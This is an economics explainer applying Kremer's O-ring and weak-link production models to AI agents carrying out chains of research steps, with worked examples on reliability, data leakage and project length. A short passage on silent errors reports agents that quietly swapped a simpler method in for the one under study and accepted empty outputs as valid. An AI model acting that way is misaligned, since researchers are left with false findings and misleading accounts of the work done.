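# Weakest-link production models applied to chains of automated research tasks

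## Research as a chain of steps that can each spoil the result

In a weakest-link production model, the poorest part of the work limits the value of the whole. Economists developed such models for factories, firms and national economies. The best known is the O-ring model, which Michael Kremer published in 1993. Scientific research has a similar structure, because a mistake at one of a study's many stages can make the finding worthless however well the researchers did everything else.

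The comparison matters more now that artificial intelligence (AI) systems carry out long stretches of research with little human help. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that handles well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company also wrote that, in the work of improving its own AI models, "capabilities advance when all the steps go right together". This raises the question of whether the output of sound research rises slightly or a great deal when AI systems make slightly fewer mistakes at each step.

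### A small project in ten steps

For example, a graduate student might spend a week or two on a machine-learning project for a hospital that wants to predict which patients will be readmitted within thirty days of going home. The usual method is logistic regression, which gives each fact about a patient a weight and adds up the weights. The student tests whether a random forest, a more flexible method that pools the votes of many decision trees, predicts better. She has records of 10,000 past hospital stays, half of which were followed by a readmission within that time. Both methods learn from 8,000 of these records, the training set. She holds back the other 2,000 as a test set, which stands in for future patients.

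| Step | What the student does | One mistake that would void the conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Asks which method predicts returns better | The work drifts to a nearby question, such as which method trains faster |
| Literature | Looks up how earlier studies defined and measured a return | A misread paper supplies the wrong definition |
| Data | Cleans the records and splits them into training and test sets | Copies of the same record land in both sets |
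| Code | Writes the programs that train the two methods | A bug scrambles the columns for one method only |
| Baseline | Sets up logistic regression as the method to beat | Poor settings cripple it, so that anything would beat it |
| Runs | Trains each method several times | The runs use a tiny sample left over from a trial |
| Metric | Computes the share of correct predictions | The script reads the training file instead of the test file |
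| Statistics | Asks whether the gap could be luck | Repeated runs on the same patients count as new patients |
| Interpretation | Decides what the gap means | A result from one hospital becomes a claim about all hospitals |
| Write-up | Reports the method and the numbers | A figure in the text comes from no run at all |

A numerical example shows how an error in the data step can spoil the result. Suppose the hospital's export lists many stays twice, once from the admissions desk and once from billing, and the student splits the records without removing the duplicates, so 30% of the test records have a copy in the training set. Suppose also that the random forest is right for 70% of new patients and logistic regression for 72%. The forest is flexible enough to store individual records, so it gets all the copied ones right and scores 0.30 × 100 + 0.70 × 70 = 79%. Logistic regression has too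 few adjustable numbers to store records, so its score stays at about 72%. The student therefore reports that the forest is seven points better, although it is two points worse on new patients.

Nothing she does later corrects the result. The code runs, the metric script computes what it should, and the write-up reports the numbers accurately. A gap of seven points on 2,000 records is far too large to be luck, so a correct statistical analysis makes the false finding look more reliable. Running the experiment ten more times would reproduce the same error each time.

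Machine-learning researchers call this fault data leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. Duplicate records are one of the eight types they list. Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 papers that documented leakage across 17 fields, affecting 294 studies in total. They also reworked the research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had reported that complex machine-learning methods far outperform logistic regression. All of those papers failed to reproduce because of leakage.

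In their preprint *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), Kapoor and Narayanan identify the faulty step in each of four papers. One team had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Two others had wrongly reused a data set with filled-in values. The fourth had included variables that stood in for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex methods did no substantively better than the older one. Readers could not have found any of the four errors from the published text.

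A *step* is one unit of work in a research project, and a *chain* is a sequence of steps in which each uses the output of earlier ones. *Per-step reliability*, q, is the probability that a given step is correct. *End-to-end success*, Q, is the probability that every step the result depends on is correct. The definition is limited to those steps because many mistakes are harmless. For example, a misspelled name in the references would not change the hospital's answer.

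The division of research into steps is partly a matter of convention. The table has ten rows. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) uses six kinds of task, from creating hypotheses to communicating results, taken from an earlier interview study. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) also starts with six categories but divides them into more than sixty tasks. Smaller steps each leave less to get wrong, so the same worker on the same project will have a higher q. A figure for per-step reliability therefore means little unless we know how big the steps are.

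### How an AI agent works through the chain

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools such as a command line, a web browser and a store of notes, so that it can pursue a goal over many actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these tools and the code that joins them to the model "scaffolding". The model receives a goal and writes an action, such as a command to open the file of hospital records. The scaffolding executes the command and returns the output, which the model uses to write the next action. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes day-to-day research as "largely a chain of these next-step decisions".

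A research agent repeats this cycle through all the stages of a project. One of the best-documented examples is The AI Scientist, which Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) built to produce complete machine-learning papers and describe in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*. It first builds an archive of ideas, each with a title, a rationale and a plan for experiments, and searches a database of publications to discard those too close to existing work. It then writes and runs code, which the more autonomous of its two versions does in four stages: producing a working implementation, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and rerunning them with parts removed to see which parts matter. Within each stage the system tries many variants of the code, and the best-performing one becomes the starting point for the next stage. The system takes notes after every experiment, then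 uses the notes and plots to fill in a blank conference template section by section. An automated reviewer then grades the paper.

The resemblance to the student's project is strongest in the handovers. The write-up draws on the notes, the notes on the runs, and the runs on the data the code prepared. The system in Trehan and Chopra's *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) had six agents for different stages, from generating ideas to outlining the paper, which passed their work along as files in a shared folder. Nothing in particular prompts an agent that opens such a file to check it for errors. Choosing the best-performing variant adds another hazard. Leaked test data raise the score, so a variant with the student's mistake would tend to win the comparison and become the basis for everything after it.

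People still do some of the steps. In a safety project that Anthropic describes, agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, while humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The human steps are part of the same chain, so a flawed rubric would have spoiled the project as thoroughly as a flawed experiment.

### Failures that stop the work and errors that do not

If the student's program refers to a column that does not exist, it halts with an error message, and she fixes the name in five minutes. Such a failure wastes time, and if nobody can repair it the project ends without a result, but it does not produce a false finding. The duplicate records, by contrast, are a *silent error*, a mistake or fabrication that does not stop the chain and is not visible in the final result.

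Rawat and Flek (2026), in *Plausible but Wrong*, built this distinction into their scoring when they tested CMBAgent, an agent system for astrophysics. For tasks with a known answer, they sorted each attempt into one of four classes. In the first, code failure, the program produced no valid output. In the second, it ran with the wrong physical settings. In the third, it ran with the right settings but made a calculation error, such as a slip in the units. The fourth class was correct work. They could detect a code failure by checking whether the output file had at least two columns of numbers and covered enough of the required range. To detect the second and third classes, where the program failed silently, they had to compare the agent's settings and results with a reference solution, which new research, almost by definition, lacks.

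An agent can make a silent error even when its code has no bugs. One of Rawat and Flek's harder tasks asked for the expansion rate of the universe from a set of supernova observations that cannot determine it without an independent measure of distance. Correct code will still return a number, but that number reflects the starting assumptions. An agent should report this, and one that presents the number as a measurement has made an error even though the code ran without crashing.

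Agents can also turn a failure that should halt the work into one that carries over into the next step. In one of Trehan and Chopra's projects, a training run hit its time limit with 1% of the steps complete, and the coding agent rewrote the program around a simpler method than the one under study. *PRBench* (2026), a test in which agents reproduce physics papers, includes a case where the scripts ran to the end without reporting an error but produced zero output. The agents typically accepted such output as valid.

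Peer review offers limited protection. The AI Scientist's best-known paper, on whether a certain training penalty helps neural networks generalize to new combinations of familiar parts, scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 conference workshop. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) reports that the system's developers inspected the code and found that roughly 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. This is the same mistake the student made, and it matters particularly here because a test set full of familiar examples is a poor measure of generalization. In the two reviews the developers reprint, the reviewers ask for more intuition, other network types and further tasks, but neither mentions the overlap.

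Whether an error goes unnoticed depends on what the checker can see. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had a language model audit AI-generated research for methodological faults. When it had only the finished paper, it classified 51% of cases correctly, which is about chance. When it also had the logs and code, it classified 74% correctly.

### Adding or multiplying

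Suppose a new version of an agent raises its probability of getting each step right from 0.95 to 0.98. How much is that gain worth?

If the steps are separate jobs, the gains from a better agent add up. For example, colleagues might ask an agent twenty unrelated questions, where each correct answer is useful on its own. If the old agent answers 19 correctly on average and the new one answers 19.6, useful output rises by about 3%.

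Now let the twenty steps form a single project whose result depends on all of them. If errors at different steps are independent of one another, the probability that the whole project is sound is the product of the twenty reliabilities:

Q = 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 for the old agent

Q = 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67 for the new one

Of a hundred such projects, the old agent produces about 36 sound ones and the new agent about 67. The same three-point improvement per step therefore raises the output of sound research by about 86%. The chance of success at each step rises by a factor of 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, and multiplying twenty of these factors together gives about 1.86.

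The right calculation for research depends partly on how the steps combine. Kremer's model multiplies them, which fits errors such as leaked test data, but a thin literature search may only make a paper somewhat less useful. The calculation also depends on whether mistakes are caught in time. If a colleague spots the duplicate hospital records before training begins, the student loses an afternoon but the project is otherwise unaffected. Finally, the product above assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't change the odds at any other step, but an agent that has misunderstood the question may well get the data, the metric and the interpretation wrong together. For the same average reliability per step, such clustering concentrates the mistakes in fewer projects, so more projects have none.

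## Kremer's O-ring production function

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked from a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where two rubber rings, called O-rings, should have sealed the gap between segments of the casing. It was 36°F (2°C) at launch, 15°F colder than at any earlier launch, and cold rubber is slow to spring back into a widening gap. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that no other part of the shuttle had contributed to the failure.

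Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used the Challenger accident to introduce a theory of why some countries produce so much more than others. The shuttle had thousands of components, and a fault in one, an O-ring, destroyed it. Kremer also notes that garments with slight flaws sell at half price, and that a company with an excellent product can fail because of bad marketing. If much of the economy works like this, small differences in workers' error rates can produce very large differences in output.

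### The equation

Kremer's firm makes a product that takes n tasks, with one worker on each. (His tasks correspond to the steps of a research project.) Its expected output is

E(y) = k^α · (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ) · nB

- E(y) is the output, y, that the firm can expect on average.
- k is the firm's capital, such as its machines. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the benefit of extra capital tails off. With α = 1/3, a firm needs eight times the capital to double its output.
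- Each q is the quality of one worker, meaning the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task on average.
- B is the output per worker, with one unit of capital, when everyone performs perfectly. Multiplying it by n gives the output of the whole team.

With k and B both set to 1, ten perfect workers produce 10 units. Ten workers of quality 0.95 produce 10 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 6. If nine are perfect and the tenth has a quality of 0.5, the team produces 5.

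Because q is an average, the same value can describe different kinds of workers. In Kremer's examples, a worker with q = 0.95 might perform the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise make the product worthless, might always leave the product with 95% of its maximum value, or might perform the task perfectly half the time and reduce the product's value to 90% of the maximum the other half.

In a chain of twenty tasks, all three kinds of worker deliver 36% of the full value on average, but the value is spread differently across their products. All-or-nothing workers make 36 perfect products in every hundred and 64 worthless ones. Workers who always lose 5% make products that are each worth 36% of the full value. Workers who are perfect half the time make a flawless product about once in a million attempts, and their typical product has lost about two-thirds of its value.

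Kremer's firms care only about average output, so he ignores the distinction between mistakes that ruin a product and mistakes that only lower its quality. The distinction matters more in research, where 36 true findings mixed with 64 false ones are much harder to use than a hundred findings that are all somewhat imprecise. End-to-end success, Q, counts only all-or-nothing mistakes, such as leaked test data.

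Kremer also assumes that different workers' mistakes are independent, which lets him multiply the averages together. The accident that gave the model its name fits this assumption poorly. The second O-ring in each joint was meant to seal the gap if the first failed. If each ring failed independently once in a hundred flights, both would fail only once in ten thousand. But the pressure of ignition bent the walls of the joint apart, which could push the first ring into the gap and lift the second off its seat. According to the Presidential Commission, NASA managers had accepted by 1982 that the backup stopped working once the rocket reached 40% of its maximum expected pressure. With this common cause, the chance of losing both rings is much closer to one in a hundred. In a chain without backups, however, clustered mistakes do less damage than independent ones.

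Kremer's model differs from ordinary models of labour mainly in assuming that quantity cannot replace quality within a chain. Two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one, and Kremer gives advertising copywriters and quarterbacks as other examples. A firm can copy the whole process to increase its output proportionally, but the share of good products stays the same.

Some evidence from AI agents is also consistent with Kremer's assumption, though it isn't a clean test of it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared several ways of organising agents into teams, and on sequential planning every kind of team reduced performance, by 39% to 70%. Kremer's rule would predict no gain from the extra agents, but not such a large loss. The paper attributes the loss to coordination, which left each agent too little of a fixed computing budget for reasoning. On web navigation, where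 agents can search in parallel, one form of teamwork improved performance by 9.2%.

### Why good workers end up together

How much is it worth to improve one worker and leave the rest alone? Differentiating the equation gives

∂E(y)/∂qᵢ = k^α · (the product of all the other q's) · nB

The value of one worker's quality therefore depends on everyone else's. In a twenty-task chain, the product of the other nineteen workers' q's is 0.83 if each q is 0.99 and 0.14 if each is 0.90. The same improvement in the twentieth worker's q is worth about six times as much in the better team.

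Differentiating again with respect to the product of the other q's gives nB · k^α, which is always positive. This positive cross derivative means that raising one input makes the others more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb apply the same logic to machines in *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, automating one task changes the return to automating the rest.

Kremer's matching result follows from this. A firm with excellent staff in all but one position has the most to lose from a careless hire, so it will pay the most for a careful one. Suppose a product takes two tasks and there are four workers, two of quality 0.9 and two of quality 0.5. Pairing like with like gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.06 units, while mixed pairs give 0.9 × 0.5 twice, or 0.90 units. The difference is the square of the gap in quality, here 0.4² = 0.16, so sorting by quality produces more whenever the qualities differ. Kremer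 gives the examples of Charlie Parker working with Dizzy Gillespie and McDonald's not hiring famous chefs. He also suggests that the result helps explain why secretaries earn more at investment banks than at ordinary retail banks.

The conclusion reverses if one worker is a backup for another, as in Kremer's example of two pilots, where the second takes over if the first fails. With the same four people, two pairs of equals would succeed with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.75, which add up to 1.74. Each mixed pair would succeed with a probability of 0.95, for a higher total of 1.90, because a good backup helps most when the other pilot is more likely to fail.

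The cross derivative also increases the damage from bottlenecks. Kremer considers an economy where quality halves in two tasks, machine maintenance and accounting. Output falls by 75% (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). The payoff to skill in every other task also falls by 75%, so workers in those tasks have less reason to train, which lowers output further.

### Why reliable workers get more capital

A firm rents capital until the last unit just earns back its rent, r. If all the workers have the same quality, q, this means

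α · k^(α−1) · q^n · nB = r

Solving for k shows that the firm's capital is proportional to q^(n/(1−α)). So is its output, because under this equation rent is always the same share, α, of output. When a firm can adjust its capital, the exponent on q therefore rises from n to n/(1−α), or from 20 to 30 with twenty tasks and α = 1/3. Raising q from 0.95 to 0.98 at each task then multiplies output by about 2.5, compared with 1.9 if capital stays fixed.

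The intuition is that a mistake wastes the capital tied up in the product as well as the labour. In AI research, that capital is mostly computing power. If an agent often ruins week-long training runs with faulty metric scripts, a laboratory would be wise to give more of those runs to an agent that rarely does. The better agent would then produce more partly because it had more runs.

The larger exponent applies only when a firm can rent more capital at an unchanged price. Kremer takes the total capital in a closed economy as fixed. If every laboratory's agents improve together while the number of chips stays the same, the laboratories bid up the price of computing until each project has about as much computing as before, and the gain falls back to q^n. One laboratory whose agents improve faster than its rivals' would still get the larger gain, by taking some of the rivals' share of the chips.

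By the same reasoning, the best workers end up making the most complicated products. Building an aircraft involves more steps than making a shirt, and a mistake in any of them can destroy the value of the rest, so aircraft makers will pay more for reliable workers. Kremer uses this to explain why rich countries tend to export aircraft and poor countries textiles.

### When workers notice mistakes along the way

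In the basic equation, everyone works at the same time, and nobody can fix a spoiled product or stop working on it. Kremer also considers production in stages, where workers can detect a mistake and avoid wasting further work. For example, in Rembrandt's workshop, one assistant prepared the canvas and another painted most of the figure. If the result was acceptable, Rembrandt painted the face and hands.

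In this variant, the best workers should work on the last stages. Suppose a product needs two stages of one day each, and the two workers succeed with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. The chance of finishing the product is 0.54 in either order. If the weaker worker goes first, 40% of attempts stop after one day, and the average attempt takes 1.6 days. If the stronger worker goes first, only 10% stop early, and the average attempt takes 1.9 days. Dividing by 0.54 gives about 3.0 days of work per finished product in the first case and 3.5 in the second.

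Kremer's proof uses the price of the unfinished product, which rises with each stage, so a later mistake destroys more value. If a worse worker held a later stage, i, and a better one an earlier stage, j, swapping them would raise their total income by (pᵢ − pⱼ) · (qⱼ − qᵢ), where p is the product's price after each stage. Both factors are positive, so the original arrangement could not last.

Kremer credits Sobel (1992), in *How to Count to One Thousand*, with a similar result. Sobel's workers count a stack of dollar bills and must start again whenever they lose count. The most accurate counters should do the last steps, for the same reason as in the workshop. The fastest should do the first steps, since those are repeated most often. Costinot, Vogel and Wang (2013), in *An Elementary Theory of Global Supply Chains*, extended the idea to trade, where countries that make fewer mistakes specialise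 in the later stages of production.

All of this assumes that someone notices the mistake. If no one detects the graduate student's duplicate hospital records, the project runs to the end, and an error in the second step wastes as much work as one in the ninth. The variant therefore describes steps that crash or fail a check, while the basic equation better describes silent errors. A laboratory that saves its strongest model for the final stages relies on something to catch the weaker model's mistakes before then.

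### What changes when the workers are copies

Much of Kremer's paper is about who works with whom, and most of that becomes trivial when one AI model does every step. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) builds on Kremer's work to model firms that employ both people and AI. In this model, skilled people are scarce, but a firm can run as many copies of an AI as it will pay computing costs for. People also have different strengths, which makes them useful to one another. In one example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. On a measure that penalises weak spots, each rates 1.8 alone, but a team with equal numbers of both rates 5. A team of identical coders still rates 1.8.

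In Kremer's model, wages rise steeply with worker quality because firms have to compete for good workers. A laboratory that has a good AI model can put a copy on all twenty steps of a research chain. This automatically matches workers of equal quality, and the laboratory doesn't have to outbid anyone for additional copies.

However, the copies are equal only in that they share the same strengths and weaknesses. A model might have a reliability of 0.99 at nineteen steps and 0.80 at a twentieth, interpreting the results. Its end-to-end success rate would be 0.66, compared with 0.82 if every step had a reliability of 0.99. Every copy has the same weakness, so the laboratory cannot find a copy that is better at interpretation. It would have to improve the model or give that step to a different model or a person. Kremer's independence assumption is also harder to defend for identical copies than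 for a team of different people.

Once matching is set aside, Kremer's results on how much capital to commit to a project and how long a project to attempt become more important. A laboratory faces both choices each time it gets a better model.

### The multiplier when the project stays the same length

If capital and the number of steps n are fixed, output is proportional to q^n. A 1% rise in q then raises output by about n%, so output has an *elasticity* of n with respect to q, or 20 for a twenty-step project.

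The elasticity of output with respect to reliability is 20 in a twenty-step chain only because the improvement reaches every step. A 1% improvement at a single step raises output by 1%, as it would if the steps were separate jobs. Kremer's large international differences arise because workers throughout one firm differ in quality from workers throughout another. A new AI model has a similar effect if it replaces the old one throughout the chain. If people do five of the twenty steps and their reliability does not change, the elasticity with respect to the model's reliability is 15.

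The remaining gain can be small even when the elasticity is high, because end-to-end success cannot exceed 1. Better reliability can therefore multiply the success rate by at most 1/q^n. The table applies this limit to a twenty-step project with independent errors.

| Per-step reliability now | Sound projects per hundred | Multiplier from halving the error rate | Largest multiplier still possible |
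| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 1.2 | 10.5 | 87 |
| 0.90 | 12 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| 0.95 | 36 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 82 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The elasticity is 20 in every row, but at q = 0.99 a 1% rise in q removes almost all the remaining error. A laboratory whose agents are at 0.80 gets almost nothing from twenty-step projects and could gain a great deal by making its agents more reliable. If its agents were already at 0.99, eliminating every remaining error would yield only about a fifth more sound projects of that length.

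The elasticity also depends on the exact form of the equation, as Kremer acknowledges. In an alternative he discusses, output is proportional to the product of the q's raised to a power, φ, that is smaller than 1/n. The cross derivative is still positive, so good workers still end up together, but the elasticity is now nφ, which is less than 1. With twenty tasks and φ = 1/40, raising every q from 0.95 to 0.98 increases output by less than 2%, compared with 86% under the original equation. Kremer regards the choice between these forms as an empirical question whose answer presumably differs between industries. Observing that skilled people work together is therefore not enough to establish that reliability has a large multiplier effect on output.

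### Choosing longer projects

A more reliable agent can also attempt something harder. Kremer lets firms choose the number of tasks, n, and writes B(n) for the value per task when everything goes right. A farmer could scatter seeds and wait, or build terraces, dig irrigation ditches and raise seedlings in a nursery. The longer method yields more if it works, but more can go wrong. The best length satisfies

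−ln q = B′(n)/B(n)

where ln is the natural logarithm and B′(n) is the extra value per task from lengthening the project slightly. The left side is the proportional loss of success from adding one more task. For q close to 1, it is roughly the error rate, 1 − q. The right side is the proportional gain in value. When q rises the loss shrinks, and under Kremer's assumptions about B the firm responds by choosing a longer project.

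A simple case gives actual numbers. Suppose a laboratory can supervise only a fixed number of projects, and that a sound project is worth an amount proportional to its number of steps. The expected value of each project is then proportional to n · q^n. Setting the derivative of this to zero gives

n = 1/(−ln q)

At q = 0.95 the best length is 19 steps (20 does equally well), and at q = 0.99 it is 99 steps. The chance of success is close to 37% in both cases, because substituting the best n into q^n gives 1/e, or about 0.37, whatever q is. The laboratory uses all of its extra reliability to take on longer projects, so it fails as often as before.

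The expected value of the laboratory's output still rises about fivefold. At the old reliability, a 19-step project has an expected value of 19 × 0.38, or about 7.2. If the laboratory kept to 19 steps with the better agent, the success rate would rise to 83% and the expected value would slightly more than double, to 15.7. Moving to 99 steps raises it to 36.6. Perfect reliability would multiply the expected value of a 19-step project by only 1/0.95¹⁹, or 2.65. If the laboratory can adjust project length, expected value is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate, so each halving of the error rate doubles it, with no ceiling as long as there are longer projects worth doing.

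The number of steps in a project depends on how finely the work is divided. Kremer points out that a waiter can count as doing one task with a reliability of 0.97, or three (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the bill) with a reliability of about 0.99 each. Under the formula, the best project length is 33 of the large tasks or 99 of the small ones, which is the same amount of work. A longer project therefore means a more ambitious one with more ways to fail, not the same project cut into smaller pieces.

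The 37% success rate depends on how a project's value grows with its length. If value grows as n^c, the best length is c/(−ln q) and the success rate at that length is e^(−c), which is 61% when c is 0.5 and 14% when c is 2. For any given c, good and bad agents have the same success rate at their best lengths, so this general conclusion does not depend on the 37% figure.

Which resource is scarce matters more. If the laboratory can supervise any number of projects but has a limited budget of agent-steps, a project with twice as many steps uses twice as much of that budget. The shortest projects are then always best if value is merely proportional to length. For 19 steps to remain the best length, a project twice as long would have to be worth four times as much, which corresponds to Kremer's formula with B(n) proportional to n. Some research may be like that, since half of a proof is usually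 worth much less than half of the whole, but routine replications probably aren't.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) arrive at the same mathematics through AI testing in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They show that the longest task a model can complete with probability s has ln(s)/ln(q) steps, assuming that accuracy is constant, errors are independent and the model never corrects itself. Setting s to 1/e gives the best project length above. AI researchers more often report the length at which success is 50%, which would be about 14 steps at q = 0.95 and 69 at q = 0.99. Under these assumptions, a laboratory with a fixed number of projects should choose projects about 44% longer than those its agents can complete half the time. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, however, some models' error rates rose as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption of constant accuracy.

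Some evidence suggests that people do respond to better agents by giving them longer work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who made at least one request for a task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. The number of active users also grew more than fivefold over roughly the same period, so part of the change may come from a different mix of people. The figure is based on what users requested, so it is evidence that projects are getting longer, but not that the failure rate has stayed level as they did.

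## Models in which the scarcest input limits output

Kremer's model multiplies the reliabilities of all the steps, so every step affects the value of the result. People often sum up the model with the proverb that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, but taken literally, the proverb describes a different rule, in which the worst step alone determines the value.

Economists often conflate the two rules. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) describes weak-link models as ones that multiply inputs to get output, which is Kremer's rule. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, explains O-ring theory with a car that can go no faster than its least capable parts allow, which is the proverb's rule. The difference matters when a laboratory decides which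 step of its research to improve.

### Sum, product and minimum

Suppose a project has three steps. An agent does two of them with a reliability of 0.99 and the third, interpreting the results, with a reliability of 0.60. The table shows what share of its full value the work has under three ways of combining the steps. The sum is divided by three so that perfect work scores 1 in every row.

| How the steps combine | Value now | Gain from raising one strong step to 1.00 | Gain from raising the weak step to 0.70 |
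| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 0.86 | 0.4% | 4% |
| Product | 0.59 | 1% | 17% |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0 | 17% |

The product and the minimum give similar results here because two of the steps are nearly perfect. They differ more if the agent is equally poor at two steps, say 0.60 at both statistics and interpretation. Improving only one of them yields a 17% gain under the product but none under the minimum, so a laboratory that believed in the minimum would expect no return until it had improved both.

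The minimum and the product differ most in a long chain of equally reliable steps. With twenty steps, raising reliability from 0.95 to 0.98 at every step increases the minimum by only 3%, but the product by 86%. The large multiplier on reliability therefore comes from Kremer's product. If research output depended only on the weakest step, a uniformly better agent would be worth no more in research than on a list of unrelated jobs.

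### The elasticity of substitution

Economists cover the cases between these extremes with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. For three inputs of equal importance, it is

Y = [(z₁^η + z₂^η + z₃^η) / 3]^(1/η)

where Y is output, each z is the amount of one input, and η sets how well a plentiful input makes up for a scarce one. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, equals 1/(1 − η). It has a direct meaning for a firm that buys its inputs: if one input becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, the firm cuts its use of that input by σ% relative to the other. Here is what the function gives for inputs of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.60.

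| σ | Type of average | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infinite | Ordinary average | 0.86 |
| 1 | Geometric mean | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | Harmonic mean | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | Between the harmonic mean and the minimum | 0.78 |
| 0 | Minimum | 0.60 |

When σ is below 1, every input is essential. Even with unlimited amounts of two inputs, the third would keep output finite. Economists usually call a model weak-link when it meets this condition, which is much milder than the strict minimum.

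Kremer's product is not in the table. The closest entry is the geometric mean, which is the product's cube root. If all three inputs improve by 1%, the product rises by about 3%, while the geometric mean and every other average in the table rise by 1%. A laboratory that knows σ can therefore tell how badly a shortage at one step will hurt, but not how much it would gain from an agent that is better at everything.

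### Weak links across an economy

In *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (2010), the Stanford economist Charles Jones used CES functions to try to explain why income per person is more than fifty times higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. He describes Kremer's model as the extreme case in which inputs combine in fixed proportions. Quantities do combine this way, since each product needs every task done once, but the qualities of the tasks still multiply.

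One of the two parts of Jones's model concerns intermediate goods, which one firm makes and another uses up, such as steel or electricity. An unreliable power supply raises costs for banks and builders, which makes it harder to finance and build new dams, which keeps power scarce. Jones found that intermediate goods make up about half of the value of what firms produce, with an average of 53% across 35 countries. An initial gain of 1% therefore adds another 0.5% when the extra output goes back into production, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%.

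Investment in machines and buildings has a similar feedback effect, with a multiplier of 3/2, so the full multiplier is 3. Doubling productivity everywhere would eventually raise output by a factor of 2³, or 8. Without intermediate goods, the factor would be 2.8. Jones illustrates the effect of intermediate goods with theft. If thieves take half the steel from the steel plant, half the cars from the car plant and half the pizzas from the delivery service, they have in effect stolen the steel three times.

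Research also uses data sets, software and findings from earlier research. An error in a shared data set, such as the one behind two of the flawed civil-war papers, can spoil many projects, and other projects may build on their results. A laboratory therefore gains more from fixing the error than any single project's accounts would show.

The other part of Jones's model is complementarity, meaning that intermediate goods are poor substitutes for one another. Its effect is smaller than the weakest-link proverb suggests, because an economy can move resources to its weak links. Suppose final output equals the smallest output among three tasks, and a worker produces 0.99 units a day at two of them and 0.60 at the third. With equal numbers of workers on each task, every three workers produce 0.60 units of final output a day. If the firm instead puts 45% of its workers on the slow task and splits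 the rest evenly, all three tasks produce at the same rate and final output per three workers rises to 0.81. In general, moving resources to equalize task outputs replaces the minimum of the tasks' productivities with their harmonic mean.

To measure these effects, Jones compared a rich country resembling the United States with a poor one resembling China or India. In his main scenario, intermediate goods made the income gap between them 6.2 times larger. The factor was 5.5 when he set σ for those goods to 1 and 6.8 when he set it close to zero. Nearly all of the amplification therefore came from the links between industries, and little from how weak the weakest was. (The model overshoots in this scenario, with an income gap of 29 times. The real gaps in 2000 were about 9 for China and 15 for India.)

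### When one task becomes free

AI could make some tasks almost free while others stay as expensive as before. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out how much output would rise. Let F be the amount of the task that becomes free, R the amount of everything else, and a and b their weights. The CES function then gives

Y^η = a · F^η + b · R^η

A firm that buys its inputs in a competitive market spends a share s = a · F^η / Y^η of its costs on F. When σ is below 1, η is negative, so F^η shrinks to zero as F grows without limit. What remains is b · R^η, which equals (1 − s) times the old Y^η. Raising this to the power 1/η gives the new output:

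new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy. If σ is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%, and if σ is 0.3, the gain would be less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti also consider free cognitive labour, which they take to be a third of the economy. This would raise output by only 19% if σ is 0.3.

They choose 0.3 partly because most estimates of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labour are well below 1. They also point out that the share of income going to owners of computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even as computing power grew rapidly. Falling prices reduce an input's share of income only if σ is below 1. Both arguments concern the whole economy, and research may be different. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses 0.61 for AI research.

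Suppose that coding makes up a share s = 40% of the cost of a typical research project and becomes free. Jones and Tonetti's formula holds all other inputs fixed, but a real laboratory would probably move its programmers to other tasks. If staff time is the only cost and everyone can do every task, the remaining tasks now have 1/(1 − s) times as many people, and the exponent in the formula rises from σ/(1−σ) to 1/(1−σ). Tadepalli derives the same exponent for the maximum research output of a fixed number of people with unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks.

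| σ | Output if the programmers leave | Output if they move to other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 2.78 |
| 0.61 | 2.22 | 3.71 |

Whether programmers leave or move to other tasks when AI takes over their work matters about as much as σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and it matters even more when AI takes over most of the work. In a May 2026 talk, Charles Jones said that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. With equal costs across links and a σ of 0.3, output rises 2.3-fold if the people who did those 17 tasks leave, but 15-fold if they can all switch to the other three.

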